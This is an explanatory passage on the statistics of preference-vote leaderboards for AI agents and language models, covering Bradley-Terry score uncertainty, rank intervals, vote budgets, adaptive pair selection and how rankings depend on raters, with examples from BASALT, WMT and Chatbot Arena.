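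The new method would be slow for agent episodes because it needs several comparisons from each person, with pairs chosen according to earlier answers. At BASALT's average of five minutes per vote, ten comparisons would take each rater about 50 minutes. Organisers can save time by instead recording which rater cast each vote and having every rater judge some of the same pairs. If the same people consistently prefer the fast arms, the leaderboard can show a separate ranking for each group of raters.

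## How certain are the scores and the ranks, and how many votes are needed?

In the running example, A leads B by 120 Elo points, but a new set of 90 votes on the same three agents would give a somewhat different lead. The *standard error* of the lead is the typical size of that variation. For Bradley-Terry scores, it depends on how much information the votes contain.

### The information in the votes

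If the model gives one agent a probability p of beating another, one vote between them provides p(1 − p) units of information about the difference between their scores, measured by the curvature of the vote's log-likelihood. With n votes on the pair, the total is n p(1 − p). A vote between equal agents provides 0.25 units. If the favourite wins 95% of the time, a vote provides about 0.05, so it takes about five such votes to match one between equal agents.

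| Pair | Votes | Fitted win rate | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-B | 30 | 67% | 6.67 |
| B-C | 30 | 67% | 6.67 |
| A-C | 30 | 80% | 4.80 |

The variance of an estimated difference is one divided by the information about it. With only the 30 direct votes, A's lead over B would be 0.69, with a standard error of 1/√6.67, or 0.39. The 95% interval would extend 1.96 standard errors either side, from −0.07 to 1.45, so we couldn't rule out that B is better.

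The votes involving C provide a second estimate, because A's lead over B is its lead over C minus B's lead over C. The variance of this indirect estimate is 1/4.80 + 1/6.67, or 0.36, which gives 2.79 units of information. The two estimates use separate votes, so their information adds up to 9.46. The standard error falls to 0.33, and the interval now runs from 0.06 to 1.33, or from 10 to 231 Elo points.

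The 60 votes involving C therefore improve the estimate as much as 13 more direct votes would, just enough for the interval to exclude zero. This holds only if odds multiply along a chain of comparisons, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

### Four ways to calculate an interval

| Method | Where the uncertainty comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Information formula | The model's own win rates | Assumes that the model is right |
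| Sandwich estimator | How far votes differ from the model's predictions | Unreliable with few votes |
| Bootstrap over votes | Refits to redrawn votes | Breaks down for unbeaten agents |
| TrueSkill's σ | Each agent's bell curve | Leaves out correlations between agents |

Jangir and colleagues used the sandwich estimator for their robot ranking. It replaces p(1 − p) with the squared gap between each result and its prediction, and is named for its formula, which places these squared gaps between two copies of the inverse information matrix. In the running example it gives the same standard errors as the information formula, because the fitted win rates match the votes exactly. But if the model predicts 80% for a pair and the favourite wins only 67%, the average squared gap is 0.24 instead of 0.16, so the information formula understates how much the votes vary.

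The information formula can also make intervals too wide. When a tie counts as half a win, a tie between two equal agents matches the model's prediction exactly, but the formula gives it the same variance as a win or a loss. With 80% ties, as in BASALT's first year, the standard error for two equal agents is more than twice as large as it should be. The sandwich estimator corrects this if each tie enters the calculation as a single vote.

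A bootstrap redraws the votes with replacement, refits the model and repeats this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the resulting scores form the interval. With plenty of votes, this interval is much the same as the one from the sandwich estimator. But if an agent has won 29 of its 30 votes, about 36% of the redraws will leave out its only defeat and give it an infinite score. If it has won all 30, every redraw will contain 30 wins, so the bootstrap can't measure the uncertainty about whether it is better than its opponents.

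Intervals based on TrueSkill's σ are most likely to be too narrow when few votes link the two agents.

In their basic form, all four methods treat votes as independent, so they give intervals that are too narrow when several votes share a recording or a rater. Machine-translation contests had a similar problem. A judge ranked five translations of one sentence, and organisers converted the ranking into ten pairwise results. *Efficient Elicitation of Annotations for Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme, 2014) treats these results as independent, but one bad translation can lose four of the ten comparisons at once.

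The remedy is to resample larger units. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) resamples whole source documents because its judgments are grouped by document. For agents that share seeds, the natural unit is the seed, with all its episodes and votes. The interval then accounts for chance variation in the recordings, but it will be rough with only ten seeds, the number BASALT had for each task in 2022.

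### Overlapping intervals do not mean a tie

Leaderboards usually print a separate interval for each agent's score. With the average score set to 1500, A's interval runs from 1553 to 1688 and B's from 1438 to 1562. The two intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference between A's and B's scores excludes zero.

The two intervals overlap whenever the lead is smaller than the sum of their margins, which is 67 + 62 = 129 points. The margin of error on the lead itself is only 111 points, because A's score is unlikely to be far too high while B's is far too low. The margin on a difference can never be larger than the sum of the two separate margins, so intervals that don't overlap are good evidence of a difference, but overlapping intervals don't show whether there is one.

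The separate intervals also depend on how the analyst fixes the scale. Setting C's score to zero removes C's margin of error and increases B's from 62 to 111 points, but the interval for A's lead over B stays the same. A leaderboard should therefore publish intervals for the differences between scores, or at least the covariance matrix from which readers can calculate them.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues studied leaderboards, most of which rank language models, and searched for the fewest votes they would have to remove, add or reverse to swap two neighbouring models. In a deliberately strict test, they also required the lower model's new interval to lie entirely above the other's. This took 13 times as many changes, on average, as swapping their places alone, but changing 5% of the votes or fewer was still enough in several datasets.

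Two agents may differ in strength even if the interval for their score difference includes zero. For example, if one agent beats another by 16 votes to 14, its estimated lead is 23 Elo points, with an interval from −101 to 148. These votes are compatible with equality, but also with a clear advantage for either agent. An organiser would need about 1,160 untied votes between two equal agents to show that they are within 20 Elo points of each other.

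### From score differences to rank intervals

An agent's rank depends only on which agents are better than it and which are worse. In *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020) use this to build confidence intervals for ranks from tests of the differences between scores. They apply the method to countries' school results and income mobility in American neighbourhoods, but it works equally well for Bradley-Terry scores.

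The method divides each pair's score difference by its standard error and treats the higher-scoring agent as clearly better if the result exceeds a chosen threshold. If b of the K agents are clearly better than a given agent and w are clearly worse, that agent's rank interval runs from b + 1 to K − w.

The usual threshold of 1.96 is too low for comparing many pairs of agents. The 17 agents in *BEDD* form 136 pairs, and if all the agents were equally good, about seven pairs would exceed 1.96 by luck. A *simultaneous* test raises the threshold until there is only a 5% chance of any false separation in the whole ranking. The free R package *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) finds this threshold by simulation. It draws random errors for all the scores at once, using their covariance matrix, and records the largest standardised difference between any two. It repeats this many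 times and takes the value that exceeds 95% of these maxima. The threshold is about 2.34 for three agents and 3.5 for 17.

| Pair | Lead ÷ standard error | Above 2.34? |
|---|---|---|
| A-B | 2.13 | No |
| B-C | 2.13 | No |
| A-C | 3.95 | Yes |

Only A and C are separated, so A's rank interval is 1 to 2, B's is 1 to 3 and C's is 2 to 3. A's lead over B was significant when tested alone, but not when all three pairs were tested together. With the same win rates and 37 votes per pair instead of 30, all three pairs would be separated, and each agent's interval would narrow to a single rank at the 95% level.

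Someone who cares about only one agent, chosen before seeing the results, can use a lower threshold because only the pairs that include that agent matter. In the running example, the threshold for A is about 2.2, and A's lead over B still falls just short of it. Mogstad and colleagues also describe a stepwise version that separates the obvious pairs first, then lowers the threshold for the rest. It would not change the intervals for the full ranking in this example.

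The same tests can identify every agent that might belong in the top few places. In the running example, A and B could each be first, but C could not. For a competition with a single prize, knowing which agents could be first is often more useful than a full set of rank intervals.

### Why bootstrapping the ranks can fail

Bootstrapped rank intervals work badly when agents are nearly equal. These intervals are found by resampling the votes many times, ranking the agents in each resample and taking the middle 95% of each agent's ranks. Suppose ten agents are almost identical, and the best one finishes eighth by chance. The resamples are drawn from the same votes, so they repeat this error and add more noise. The best agent might finish between third and tenth in nearly all of them, and its interval would then leave out its true rank of first. A simultaneous test would usually find no clear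 differences and give the best agent an interval of 1 to 10.

Mogstad and colleagues prove that bootstrap confidence intervals for ranks aren't guaranteed to have their stated coverage when there are more than two agents. If an agent is exactly tied with others, the probability that its interval contains its true rank tends to zero as the number of agents grows.

However, the bootstrap did well in *Simulating Human Judgment in Machine Translation Evaluation Campaigns* (Koehn, 2012). Koehn simulated votes on 15 translation systems of known true quality and compared two ways to calculate rank intervals. One was the bootstrap. The other counted how many systems were significantly better or worse than a given system in a *sign test*, which uses only the direct wins and losses between two systems.

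| Votes | Average ranks covered, sign test | Average ranks covered, bootstrap | Missed true rank, sign test | Missed true rank, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.1 | 4.6 | 0.8% | 3.4% |
| 30,000 | 5.4 | 3.3 | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| 50,000 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 0.9% | 2.1% |

The bootstrap intervals were much narrower, and they missed the true rank less than 5% of the time. This is consistent with the proof because Koehn drew the systems' qualities evenly from a wide range, so large groups of nearly equal systems were rare, and his error rates are averages over all the systems. The eight BASALT teams with almost the same average score in 2022 are much closer to the case where the bootstrap fails.

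Sign tests would not help with the BASALT votes either. If the untied votes were spread evenly, each pair would have only three or four per task, and even a 4-0 result has a p-value of 0.125. Simultaneous tests on the Bradley-Terry score differences are a better choice because they also use the indirect evidence.

### Reporting groups that the votes cannot separate

Machine-translation researchers faced this problem at WMT, an annual contest in which people compared the output of many systems. In slides on the 2015 results, the organisers called a total ranking of systems "somewhat bogus", partly because many of the systems used similar methods. By then they were publishing groups of systems instead. They resampled the votes 1,000 times, ranked the systems each time, and discarded each system's 25 best and 25 worst ranks. They then put systems in the same group if the ranges of their remaining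 ranks overlapped.

Sakaguchi and colleagues reproduce results for French-to-English translation from Bojar, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2013), in which 13 systems fall into eight groups. One system is alone in first place, two share a range of ranks from 2 to 3, and the next three have ranges of 4 to 5, 4 to 5 and 5 to 6. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) uses the same approach for a text-generation contest, with 200 runs of TrueSkill on randomly sampled pairs.

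Groups are easy to read, but they can hide differences that the votes clearly support. In another contest that Koehn analysed, 14 of 15 systems fell into a single group because a chain of overlapping ranges connected them, although the best of the 14 had a range of 1 to 3 and the worst had a range of 12 to 14. In the running example, A's interval overlaps B's and B's overlaps C's, so all three agents form one group, even though A is clearly better than C.

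Organisers should report each agent's rank interval and list the pairs of agents whose order is clear from the votes. If they also group the agents, they should explain that agents in the same group may not be equal.

### How many votes are enough?

The number of votes needed depends mainly on how close the agents are. If one agent truly wins a share p of untied votes against another, the difference in their scores is ln(p/(1 − p)). A 95% interval based on direct votes is expected to just exclude zero when

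n = 1.96² / [p(1 − p) × ln(p/(1 − p))²].

At a win rate of 55%, this gives about 385 untied votes. But luck makes the observed lead smaller than the true one about half the time, so 385 votes give only a 50% chance of separating the agents. An 80% chance, the usual target for statistical *power*, requires about 790 votes, calculated by replacing 1.96 with 2.80.

| True win rate | Gap in Elo points | Untied votes for 50% power | Untied votes for 80% power |
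|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 14 | 2,400 | 4,900 |
| 55% | 35 | 385 | 790 |
| 60% | 70 | 97 | 199 |
| 67% | 120 | 36 | 74 |
| 75% | 191 | 17 | 35 |

Halving the gap between two agents' scores roughly quadruples the number of votes needed to tell them apart. Organisers should therefore decide in advance how small a difference is worth detecting, because trying to separate every pair could use up any budget.

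The total number of votes needed, including ties, is the number of untied votes divided by the share of votes that have a winner. On BASALT's animal-pen task in 2022, this share was 56%, so 790 untied votes would require about 1,400 votes in total. At the competition's price of $4.87 per vote, comparing one pair of agents on one task would cost about $6,900, nearly half the cost of the whole evaluation.

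A full ranking needs far fewer votes than this suggests because it also uses indirect evidence. If K similar agents all meet equally often, the difference between any two is estimated as precisely as if that pair had K/2 times as many direct votes. The total needed is then K − 1 times the number in the table. To have an 80% chance of separating any given pair of 17 agents at a 55% win rate, organisers would need about 12,600 untied votes, rather than the 107,000 needed with direct votes alone. With the higher threshold for the whole ranking, the total rises to about 30,000.

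By the same rule, the 2022 competition's roughly 480 untied votes per task gave as much information about each pair of agents as about 30 direct votes between them. Even if the votes were independent and evenly spread, the margin of error on the gap between two similar agents was about 124 Elo points on a single task. The scores were precise enough to separate the humans from the random agent, but not to rank the agents in the middle of the table.

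Koehn's simulations show that the last few pairs of systems can take many more votes to separate than the rest. With six systems about as varied as those at WMT, sign tests needed 2,000 votes to separate half of the pairs, 10,000 to separate 80%, and 45,000 to separate 90%.

Translation contests could collect votes on that scale because the judgments were quick. WMT (2016) reports 542,000 pairwise judgments from 939 hours of work by 150 people, or about six seconds per judgment. BASALT's raters took 5.1 minutes per vote in 2022, about fifty times as long. For long episodes, organisers will usually have to accept wide rank intervals or compare fewer agents.

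Extra votes also stop helping once the main source of uncertainty is the small number of episodes. Suppose two agents are equally good overall, but each leads on some seeds, and the gap between them varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 174 Elo points. With ten seeds, the average gap has a margin of error of about 108 points, even if thousands of raters judge every pair of recordings. Recording 40 seeds would halve that margin, so organisers may do better to spread the same votes over more episodes.

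### Which pairs should raters judge next?

Votes between evenly matched agents give the most information, but the best pair to compare also depends on what the organiser wants to know. Suppose the organiser in the running example can pay for ten more votes and wants to know whether A is better than B. The standard error of A's lead over B is 56 Elo points. Ten more votes on A-B would reduce it to about 51, while spending them on A-C or B-C would only reduce it to about 55.

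To find a winner, raters should concentrate on the agents that could still be first. For a complete ranking, they should spend most of their time on neighbouring agents whose order is uncertain. Very strong and very weak agents need enough votes to place them roughly, after which more one-sided comparisons add little.

Sakaguchi and colleagues turned this into a procedure for ranking translation systems. The software picks a system whose score is still uncertain, then randomly draws an opponent, favouring systems with similar scores. The researchers report that this can substantially reduce the number of judgments needed. The random draw also produces some pairs with dissimilar scores, which are needed to check the model's fit.

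For Bradley-Terry leaderboards, Oyarhoseini and colleagues choose the pairs they predict will reduce uncertainty most. They approximate the variance of an agent's score by one divided by the total information in its own votes. This is quick to calculate, and in their tests, choosing pairs this way reduced uncertainty with fewer votes than a method like Chatbot Arena's. But like TrueSkill's σ, the approximation doesn't show when two groups of agents have never been compared with each other. For a dozen or so agents, it is easy to calculate the exact effect of each possible vote on the score differences that matter.

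Choosing pairs in response to earlier votes can bias the scores. Suppose an agent truly wins half its votes against a baseline. The software collects two votes, drops the agent if it lost both, and otherwise collects two more. A quarter of the time, the agent is dropped with a win rate of 0%. In the remaining cases, its win rate averages 58%. The overall average is 44% rather than 50%, because an agent that loses its first two votes gets no further votes that could raise its win rate. The usual 95% intervals assume a schedule fixed in advance, so they can miss the true value more than 5% of the time.

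Repeatedly checking the results causes a similar problem. If organisers compare two equal agents, check for a significant difference ten times at regular intervals, and stop as soon as they find one, they will declare a winner 19% of the time instead of 5%. In 2021, BASALT's organisers also used the results to decide when to stop, ending the vote when the order looked reasonably stable.

A two-stage design avoids most of this. Organisers can use adaptive voting to find the agents still in contention, then collect a fixed number of new votes on every pair of finalists and calculate the intervals from those votes alone. The final intervals are somewhat less precise because they ignore the earlier votes. If that design is too expensive, organisers can stop when the intervals reach a chosen width, regardless of which agent is ahead. This stopping rule does little harm for closely matched agents,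 because the width depends mostly on the number of votes and hardly at all on which agent won them.

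## Would different raters produce the same ranking?

Suppose three raters each cast 10 of the 30 votes on A and B in the running example. The first chose A all 10 times, the second 8 times and the third only twice, so A wins by 20 votes to 10. If someone with the third rater's preferences had replaced the second rater, B would have won by 16 votes to 14.

Intervals that assume independent votes can't show whether different raters would produce the same ranking, because they are calculated as if 30 different people had each cast one of the 30 votes. One person's votes all reflect the same tastes, knowledge and habits. A rater who cares most about location will favour the agent that places its waterfalls well whenever it appears, and a rater who picks the left video when unsure will keep doing so. After a while, further votes from the same person add little to what we know about other people's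 preferences.

### Redrawing raters with all their votes

Rater resampling measures how much a ranking depends on who voted. It is a bootstrap that redraws people instead of single votes:

1. Group the votes by rater.
2. Draw as many raters as took part, with replacement. If the draw picks someone twice, count all their votes twice. If it misses someone, leave all their votes out.
3. Refit the ranking with the same model and the same rule for ties.
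4. Record each agent's rank and the differences between scores.
5. Repeat this a thousand times or more.

Three raters give only 27 possible draws, and B finishes ahead in 7 of them, or 26%. If we instead redrew individual votes from the same 20-10 total, B would finish ahead only about 2% of the time.

Three raters are far too few for a real analysis, and even nine are hardly enough. With nine, the bootstrap makes standard errors about 6% too small, and no resample can include a preference that none of the nine has. Some resamples will also omit the only rater who saw a strong agent lose, which gives that agent an infinite score unless the model includes Newman's imaginary opponent.

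Organisers can summarise a thousand rankings with Kendall's tau, which takes the number of pairs of agents that two rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. If a redraw gives B, A, C instead of A, B, C, two pairs agree and one doesn't, so tau is 1/3. With 17 agents, the same swap at the top gives a tau of 0.985. Because tau can be close to 1 even when the winner changes, organisers should also report the share of refits in which the leading agent stays first. For a competition with several prizes, they can add the *top-k overlap*, which is the share of the original top k agents that remain in the top k. If two of three prizewinners stay in the top three, the overlap is 67%.

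*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) defines the stability of a ranking similarly. It draws random subsets of the raters and averages a tie-adjusted Kendall's tau between each subset's ranking and the ranking from all raters. Each subset's votes also count towards the full ranking, so the two will agree better than rankings from separate groups of people would. A stable ranking can also be wrong, since a method that ignored the votes and listed the agents alphabetically would score a perfect 1.

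### What a small correlation does to the running example

The *within-rater correlation* measures how much more alike two votes are when the same rater casts both. At 0, knowing who voted doesn't help to predict the vote. At 1, each rater always votes the same way on a given pair. If each rater casts m votes with a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of an estimate grows by a factor of about

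1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Suppose nine raters each cast ten of the 90 votes in the running example, with a correlation of 0.1. The factor is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so standard errors are multiplied by √1.9, or about 1.38.

| | Independent votes | Ten votes per rater, correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of A's lead over B | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| 95% interval for the lead | 0.06 to 1.33 | −0.19 to 1.57 |
| The same interval in Elo points | 10 to 231 | −32 to 273 |
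| Share of refits with A first | 98% | 94% |
| Equivalent number of independent votes | 90 | 47 |

The interval for A's lead over B now includes zero, so we can no longer be confident that A ranks first, even if we test that lead alone. A's lead over C is still 2.9 standard errors, which is enough to rank A above C even in a test of the whole ranking.

A correlation of 0.1 is easy to overlook, because two votes on A and B would agree 60% of the time if they came from the same rater and 56% of the time if they came from different raters. With the same correlation, a typical rater's own chance of choosing A over B would lie between 52% and 82%.

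The factor of 1.38 is approximate because the formula treats all of a rater's votes as equally correlated. That makes sense if each rater judges only one pair of agents, but raters who judge all three pairs could have a different effect. For example, a rater who especially likes C will favour it over both A and B, which hardly changes A's lead over B.

The formula also assumes that everyone casts the same number of votes. If they don't, m should be the sum of the raters' squared vote counts divided by the total number of votes. If one rater cast 50 of the 90 votes and the other eight cast 5 each, the average would still be ten votes per rater, but the variance would be 3.9 times what it would be if the votes were independent, and the standard error would be nearly double. This matters for competitions like BASALT in 2022, where about ten people cast at least 40% of the votes.

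Asking the same people for more votes soon adds little information. In 2021, eight people cast all of BASALT's votes. If each person's votes have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, even an unlimited number of votes from eight people would give no more information about a pair of agents than 80 independent votes. Recruiting more raters and limiting how many votes each can cast works better. At the same correlation, 90 votes from 30 people give as much information as 75 independent votes, while 90 votes from nine people give as much as 47. But organisers who use 30 people have to recruit, test and instruct 21 more of them.

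### Redrawing seeds and episodes as well

Organisers can redraw seeds in the same way as raters, keeping every recording and vote that belongs to each seed drawn. In the 2022 BASALT competition, each agent had one recording per seed, so redrawing seeds also accounts for luck within an episode. If agents have several recordings per seed, organisers can redraw each agent's recordings within every seed. Each vote's weight is then the number of times one of its recordings was drawn multiplied by the number of times the other was drawn.

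| What the bootstrap redraws | What it keeps fixed | What the refits estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Recordings | How the order would vary if similar people watched the same videos |
| Seeds, with their recordings | Raters | How it would vary if the same people watched the agents in other worlds |
| Recordings within each seed | Raters and seeds | How much it depends on luck in single attempts |
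| Raters and seeds | Agents | How it would vary if organisers repeated the whole evaluation |

Redrawing raters and seeds together takes a little more care because each rater votes on many seeds and each seed has votes from many raters. The raters and seeds are drawn separately, and each vote's weight is the number of times its rater was drawn multiplied by the number of times its seed was drawn. If a rater is drawn twice and a seed three times, that rater's votes on that seed each count six times. Votes are left out if their rater or seed isn't drawn. With 65 raters and ten seeds, each redraw leaves out about three-fifths of the votes.

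This joint bootstrap is cautious. It triples the part of the variance that comes from chance in single votes, so if neither raters nor seeds matter, its intervals will be about 1.7 times too wide. A less wasteful method is to run three separate bootstraps, over raters, seeds and single votes, and combine the variances they give for a score difference:

total variance = variance over raters + variance over seeds − variance over votes.

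We subtract the variance from redrawing votes because the bootstraps over raters and seeds both include the chance variation in single votes. Suppose the standard error of A's lead over B is 78 Elo points when we redraw raters, 70 when we redraw seeds and 56 when we redraw votes. The combined standard error is √(78² + 70² − 56²), or about 89 points.

### Swapping one group of raters for another

Resampling raters estimates how the ranking might change with more people like those who voted. BASALT's raters in 2022 were Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a Minecraft quiz, so resampling them cannot show how professional players or complete newcomers would have voted. Organisers would have to show the same pairs to both groups to find out.

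Jha analysed two datasets of this kind, both containing judgments of text. In one, two crowd workers and two experts compared the same pairs of answers from six language models. On the 2,885 pairs where neither group was split, the groups gave different verdicts 23.6% of the time and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. In the other dataset, a benchmark's authors and a group of recruited experts chose opposite winners in 8.5% of 246 cases. Yet in both datasets, the two groups ranked the six models in the same order.

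The orders matched because most of the disagreements cancelled out. In the first dataset, replacing experts with crowd workers raised some models' win rates and lowered others', with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points. Two models swap places only if their changes differ by more than the gap between them, and that difference had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Four of the five gaps between neighbouring models were at least 2.5 points. The other was 0.8 points, so those two models had a 38% chance of swapping.

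Jha then estimated what would happen on larger leaderboards if the models were spread evenly over the same range of win rates.

| Number of models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that at least one model changes place |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 99.97% |

A bootstrap of the six-model data also gave 28%, which supports the first row. But it resampled the pairs of answers, not the raters, so it doesn't show whether other experts would have agreed with these ones. The other rows are extrapolations that assume the changes are independent and follow a bell curve. They also use a strict test, in which a swap between 14th and 15th place counts as much as a new winner. Some of the change in win rates would probably also have occurred between two groups of experts, since the two experts who judged the same pair disagreed 50.1% of the time.

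The percentages therefore don't apply directly to agents. BASALT's 17 agents ranged from human experts to random key presses, a much wider spread than six language models are likely to have. But a different group of raters could easily reorder the eight teams with nearly equal average scores.

### Leaving out one rater at a time

A simple way to check whether one rater decided a result is to remove that rater's votes and refit the ranking, then repeat this for every other rater. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* did this with 15 experts and 150 Chinese paintings in three categories, with five experts to a category. The five experts in each category compared the same 612 pairs of paintings on five qualities, such as composition, and also scored each painting from 1 to 5. Rank correlation measures the agreement between two rankings and is 1 when the orders are identical.

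| Rankings compared | Pairwise votes | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Four experts and all five | 0.975 | 0.953 |
| Three experts and all five | 0.947 | 0.910 |
| One expert and all five | 0.860 | 0.791 |
| Two separate groups from the five | 0.836 | 0.757 |

Pairwise votes gave more stable rankings than marks in every row, which further supports comparing. But the two rankings behind the 0.975 figure share four of their five experts, so it doesn't mean that new experts would produce nearly the same order. The last row is a better test of that because it compares separate people. It probably understates the agreement between full panels, since it splits five experts into groups of two and three. With the usual correction for group size, the correlation between two separate panels of five would be about 0.91.

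Two rankings can also correlate highly and still differ near the top. Leaving out one expert replaced an average of 1.4 of the top ten paintings when the ranking used votes, and 2.9 when it used marks. Losing an expert doesn't explain all of the change in the vote rankings, because refitting Elo to the votes of all five experts gave a correlation of only 0.991 with the original ranking.

Each painting expert cast 612 votes per quality, while BASALT's raters averaged about 12 per task. When most raters cast so few votes, leaving out one of them will hardly change an agent ranking. Leaving out one rater is a more useful test for those who cast the most votes, because removing one of them could change the order of closely matched agents.

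### Removing the votes that matter most

Another test looks for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the winner. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied it to several leaderboards in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. Testing the removal of every pair of votes in their largest set of human votes, from Chatbot Arena, would require more than a billion refits, so they estimate how much removing each vote would change the gap between two models. They then remove the votes with the largest effect and refit once to check that the order has changed. This takes less than three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes.

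| Dataset | Votes or games | Removed to change first place | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% |
| WebDev Arena (websites built by language models) | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

In the two Chatbot Arena votes, second-placed GPT-4-1106-preview lost to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. As in Elo, a vote affects a Bradley-Terry score more when the result is more surprising, so these two defeats lowered its score much more than defeats by a close rival would have. Without them, the model moved up to first.

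Oyarhoseini and colleagues ran a similar search and also found that removing 92 votes was enough on MT-Bench. But their count was 5 on the Chatbot Arena data and 179 on WebDev Arena, where Huang and colleagues' count was only 18. Both searches choose votes by approximation and can miss a smaller set, so removing fewer votes might also be enough.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because it used expert raters and carefully designed questions. That may be part of the reason, but MT-Bench also has only six models, and they found that rankings are harder to change when scores are further apart. The basketball result supports this second explanation, because removing 17 of nearly 110,000 games changed the top team even though no rater decides who wins.

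Changing votes chosen for their effect on the ranking alters it more than changing the same number at random. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues reversed 30 chosen Chatbot Arena votes, Kendall's tau with the original ranking fell to about 0.985. Removing 30 chosen votes lowered it to 0.994, while 30 random changes left it close to 1. These results don't show that the ranking would stay stable if the raters were resampled, because 30 votes are only 0.05% of that dataset, while a bootstrap over single votes leaves out about 37% of them in each redraw.

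The two tests can give very different results, as the running example shows. Someone would have to remove 14 of its 90 votes, or 16%, to bring A and B level. By that measure, the example is more robust than any dataset in the table. Yet with the correlated votes described earlier, A loses first place in 6% of refits, because 90 votes from nine people are not much evidence. Worst-case removal can prove that a result depends on a few votes, but to judge whether different raters would produce the same ranking, we need resampling, which estimates how often the result would change with a new sample.

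For Chatbot Arena, the removal test mostly confirms that the top two models were tied. Each had thousands of votes, so a lead that disappears when two votes are removed is much smaller than its standard error. But Huang and colleagues also found leaderboards where bootstrap intervals showed a single leader, and that model was no longer the sole leader after they removed a small share of the votes.

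Organisers of agent competitions could use the search to decide which votes to check. If the result depends on five votes, someone should watch the videos those raters compared and read their justifications. Organisers should remove a vote only for a reason that would apply to any vote, such as copied text. A vote from a rater who honestly preferred the weaker agent is valid, and removing it because it changes the result would let the organiser choose the winner.

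### What the BASALT votes could show

The public BASALT votes allow most of these tests on real agents. Milani and colleagues break down their analyses by task and by agent, which leaves open how much the ranking depends on who voted. Each record in their dataset identifies the two agents and the two videos, and includes the rater's answers. They don't mention a rater code in their description of a record, but they also released a list of anonymised workers whose answers they rejected, which suggests that the votes can be grouped by rater.

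If so, an analyst could leave out the rejected workers, fit Davidson's model to each task, and then redraw the 65 raters a thousand times, each time recalculating the competition's normalised averages and recording which teams finished first, second and third. GoUp would probably stay first in nearly every redraw because its lead was so large. UniTeam and voggite, which were almost level behind it, would probably change places often. The analyst could then redraw the seeds to see whether they matter more than the raters.

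Two further checks would need only a few refits. The analyst could leave out each of the ten busiest raters in turn, and could also compare a ranking based only on those ten people's votes with one based on everyone else's. Those two rankings would differ somewhat because each uses fewer votes, so the analyst should also split the raters at random many times and see whether the busiest ten disagree with the rest more than random groups of similar size do.

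The analyst could use the same data to estimate the within-rater correlation, which was assumed to be 0.1 above. This would mean comparing how often two votes on the same pair of agents agree when one rater cast both and when two different raters did. The two votes should come from different seeds, because votes on the same recordings will tend to agree whoever casts them. Each pair has so few votes that the analyst would have to pool all the pairs.

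A bootstrap would still leave out one source of variation, because it reuses the pairs that the original raters saw. In 2022 the software chose each pair based on earlier votes, so different raters would also have seen different pairs.

### Models that include the rater

Instead of adjusting the intervals afterwards, an analyst can add raters to the model itself. A natural extension of Bradley-Terry gives rater r a personal adjustment u<sub>r,i</sub> for each agent i, so that the log-odds that this rater prefers i to j are

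(s<sub>i</sub> + u<sub>r,i</sub>) − (s<sub>j</sub> + u<sub>r,j</sub>).

With 65 raters and 17 agents, that makes 1,105 adjustments per task, more than the number of votes on any BASALT task, so the votes can't determine them all. The usual solution is to assume that the adjustments follow a bell curve around zero and estimate its standard deviation, which measures how much tastes vary. The model then pulls each rater's estimated preferences towards the group average, more strongly for raters who cast few votes.

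How strongly the model should pull a rater's estimate toward the group average depends on the within-rater correlation. If the correlation is 0.1, the rater's own record on a pair of agents should get 25% of the weight after three votes, 53% after ten and 92% after a hundred, and the group average should get the rest. For example, if the group chooses A over B 67% of the time and one rater has chosen A all ten times, the best estimate of that rater's chance of choosing A again is about 84%. Most BASALT raters cast far fewer than ten votes on any pair, so the model would learn very little about them as individuals.

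An analyst can also model simpler habits, such as a preference for the video on the left. This adds one number per rater, which is still hard to estimate from a few votes. If someone with no such preference casts ten votes, the share for the left video has a standard error of 16 percentage points, so seven out of ten would be unremarkable. After a hundred votes, the standard error is 5 points, and choosing the left video 70 times would be strong evidence of a habit.

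Other models estimate how reliable each rater is. Bonagiri and colleagues assume that every response has a true quality level, such as incorrect, partly correct or correct. For each rater they estimate a *confusion matrix*, the probability that the rater gives each label to a response at each true level. With three levels, this requires six numbers per rater. Their software alternates between estimating the true levels and the raters' matrices until the estimates stop changing much. Each response's credit is then an average of the credit for each level, weighted by the probability that the response has that level. An agent's score is the average credit of its responses.

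Bonagiri and colleagues prove that, as the number of judged responses grows without limit, rankings from this method stop depending on which of the original raters are included, provided the model is correct. These conditions are hard to meet in an evaluation where a typical rater casts a dozen votes per task. The method takes graded labels, so the researchers had to convert pairwise votes into three levels of correctness before using them.

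The harder problem is telling whether raters who often disagree with the majority are careless or have different tastes. A reliability model gives such raters' votes less weight, which is reasonable if they are careless. But if most raters like fast robot arms and a minority consistently prefers careful ones, the model will give the minority's votes less weight just because their tastes differ. The model with personal adjustments accounts for such tastes, but it will also count a careless rater's random choices as preferences if there are too few votes to tell the two apart.

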